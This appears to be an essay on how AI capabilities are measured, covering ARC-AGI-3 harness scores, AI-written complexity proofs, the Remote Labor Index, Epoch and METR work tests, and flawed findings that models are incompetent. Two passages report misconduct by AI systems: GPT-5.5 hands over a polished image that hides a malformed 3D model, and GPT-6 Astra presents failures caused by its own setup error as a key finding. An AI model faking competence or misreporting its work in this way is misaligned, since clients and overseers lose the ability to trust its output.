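The Next Web's headline *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far. The adapter supplied no rules or solutions, and only let the model keep more of its own reasoning. A person who had to rely on written notes after forgetting everything else would also do worse. The 99.9 per cent fairly measures what Astra can do with the memory system its maker designed for it. The right figure for comparing Astra with models that took the test in the standard harness is 62.7.

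With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and taken the median for each level among those who completed it. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much real work has neither.

Published scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's draft announcement, sent to journalists, gave Astra 98.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and the published version gave 99.99. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at the maximum setting, so OpenAI had probably switched to the best of several settings. OpenAI told Fortune that changes between a draft and the final version are normal. The Next Web adds that the announcement's score for a rival model, Fable 5.1, on the mathematics test FrontierMath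 changed from 87.8 per cent to 78 and then to 83 after publication.

### Proofs that nobody could have leaked

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger grids, both are sums of products that take one number from each row and column, with minus signs on half of the determinant's products. A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but a standard shortcut computes the determinant with a few thousand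 multiplications. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's width.

The usual ways of faking competence can't explain this result. Nobody had a proof of this open problem, so the models could not have memorised one or picked one up from a questioner's hints. A lenient judge can't explain the result either, because both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules, however well the proof is written. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but that is far less work than checking the proof.

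By the earlier calculation, an incompetent system has almost no chance of passing this test, but the test measures competence in mathematical research. The next day OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, meaning that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers takes about *n*^2.25 operations and no fewer. This is more evidence of depth in the same field. It adds little evidence about whether a model can run a payroll or comfort a bereaved customer, since even a famous mathematician may be very bad at both.

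Mathematics also suits a machine that can try thousands of approaches, because a checker can reject the bad ones automatically. Most office work has no such checker. Companies announce the problems their models solve and usually say little about the ones they don't, so we can't tell from a few celebrated proofs how often the models succeed.

### Freelance projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index covers far more kinds of work, with 240 real freelance projects in fields including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects (6) when the index was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later succeeded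 on 15.8 per cent (38). With only 240 projects, Fable 5's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 21 per cent.

The agents' setup had changed along with the models. The later agents could operate more than 30 professional programs by mouse and keyboard, and each had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The rise therefore reflects the combined effect of the models and better tools. Employers would want to know that combined effect, but it is hard to say how much the models themselves improved.

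One project was a modern case of faked competence. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, which a professional would produce from a 3D model of the room. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator. Its 3D model of the room was malformed, but an evaluator could discover this only by opening the file.

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted until the judge's overall pass rate on earlier models matched theirs. On newer models, the judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.25 per cent for the human evaluators, and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 per cent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still be used to track progress.

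Epoch AI tested models on the work its own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch applies to employees. None of the finished tasks was acceptable without revision. Even with many examples of Epoch's house style, Fable 5.1 crammed too much information into a chart that a staff designer had kept simple.

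A new round in November included stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is good evidence that the highest combined score doesn't guarantee acceptable work. It is weaker evidence about how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, the models will always seem to fail at what remains.

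OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives internal company figures. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They handled 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared such figures with benchmark-based forecasts, which convert Epoch's index into METR's time horizons at an 80 per cent success rate. The forecast horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. A horizon measured on well-defined software tasks doesn't translate directly into hours of office work. But the gap doesn't prove that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because the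 two kinds of figure come from different tasks.

The Remote Labor Index casts doubt on the idea of a time horizon for mixed work. Agents succeeded about as often on long projects as on short ones, or slightly more often. A program may take minutes to produce digital art that would take a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

### METR's November update

METR tried to find out how far progress on tidy tasks carries over to messier ones. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results that included much longer and more open-ended tasks than before. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's account of the results, some abilities were still improving exponentially, and models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

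In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is a likely explanation, because a program can immediately check whether a model's code works during training, but researchers may need months to learn whether a new line of research was worth pursuing.

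The test-design result would be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human proposals the same staff would reject, since most people's research ideas are poor too. Even so, it fits Epoch's findings that models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up a style from examples, and that they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

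### Mistaken verdicts of incompetence

In Epoch's October trial, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Human researchers have made much the same mistake. In June 2025 a team at Apple, including some of the people who had written the kiwi problems, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave puzzles to models that reason at length before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with a few disks, but beyond a certain number their accuracy fell to zero, even when the researchers gave them a procedure for solving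 the puzzle. The team concluded that the models' reasoning had fundamental limits.

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he wrote partly as a joke and which listed Claude Opus as an author. He raised three objections:

- A stack of *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. The models had to write out every move and could run out of room. Some said that they were stopping for this reason.
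- In another puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, so models got zero for failing to do the impossible.
- When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, the models he tried did well.

The output limit doesn't explain every failure, because models also failed on stacks whose solutions would have fit within it. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the disk and river-crossing puzzles later that summer. They found that models still had trouble at about eight disks, even when they could solve the puzzle in stages. But the models easily solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the tests used only solvable puzzles.

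A very small error rate can also cause a total collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time would finish a ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, in about 36 per cent of attempts. With the same accuracy per move, it would practically never finish a 15-disk puzzle. Apple's experiment is good evidence that models in 2025 were unreliable at writing out long sequences without tools, but weak evidence that they could not reason. The failures on impossible river crossings are no evidence of that at all, because the fault was in the test, as it is when software tests reject working repairs.

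An accurate finding of failure can also go out of date quickly. In March 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT gave leading models the six proof problems from that year's US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. *Proof or Bluff?*, their paper, reports that most models scored below 5 per cent and that a newer Google model, added soon afterwards, scored about 25 per cent. In July the same group found that the best publicly available model scored about 31 per cent on the International Mathematical Olympiad, too low for a bronze medal. Within days, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

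*Proof or Bluff?* was a careful test that used new questions and human markers. It correctly showed that high scores on final answers had hidden bad proofs. But its results supported a conclusion only about the models of that spring, not about language models in general, and by the summer some models could write proofs.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf use "anthropocentric bias" for two ways of underrating a model by treating people as the standard. An evaluator may overlook an obstacle that stops a model from showing an ability it has, or may dismiss a model's success because people do the task differently.

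Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found such an obstacle in tests of sentences with clauses nested inside one another. Earlier researchers had concluded that models handled these sentences worse than people did, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave large models a few examples first, they matched or beat the people. Comparisons can also unfairly favor models. ARC Prize notes that its human players couldn't run code, so their results aren't directly comparable with those from a harness that lets Astra write its own software tools.

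Testers find it harder to avoid dismissing an unfamiliar method, because the method is sometimes a shortcut, and they have to change the task to tell.

People who know a test well can also be wrong about what machines will find hard. ARC Prize expected that even a model that could solve its games would need many more actions than a person, but Astra needed about half as many per level on average. People may also keep citing old scores after a test's organisers have replaced them. On 8 November 2026, a reader commenting on Hong, Burnham and Bye's post still gave 2.5 per cent as the best result on the Remote Labor Index.

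In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were the only group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd had been more optimistic than most but had also underestimated progress. He had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September.

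Some of the forecasts were about benchmarks, where leaks or gaming could make progress look faster than it was. Those problems affect revenue much less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Customers can overrate a product, as Nate's investors allegedly did, and revenue doesn't show which tasks the models do well. But many of these customers use the models every day, on work whose results they can check.
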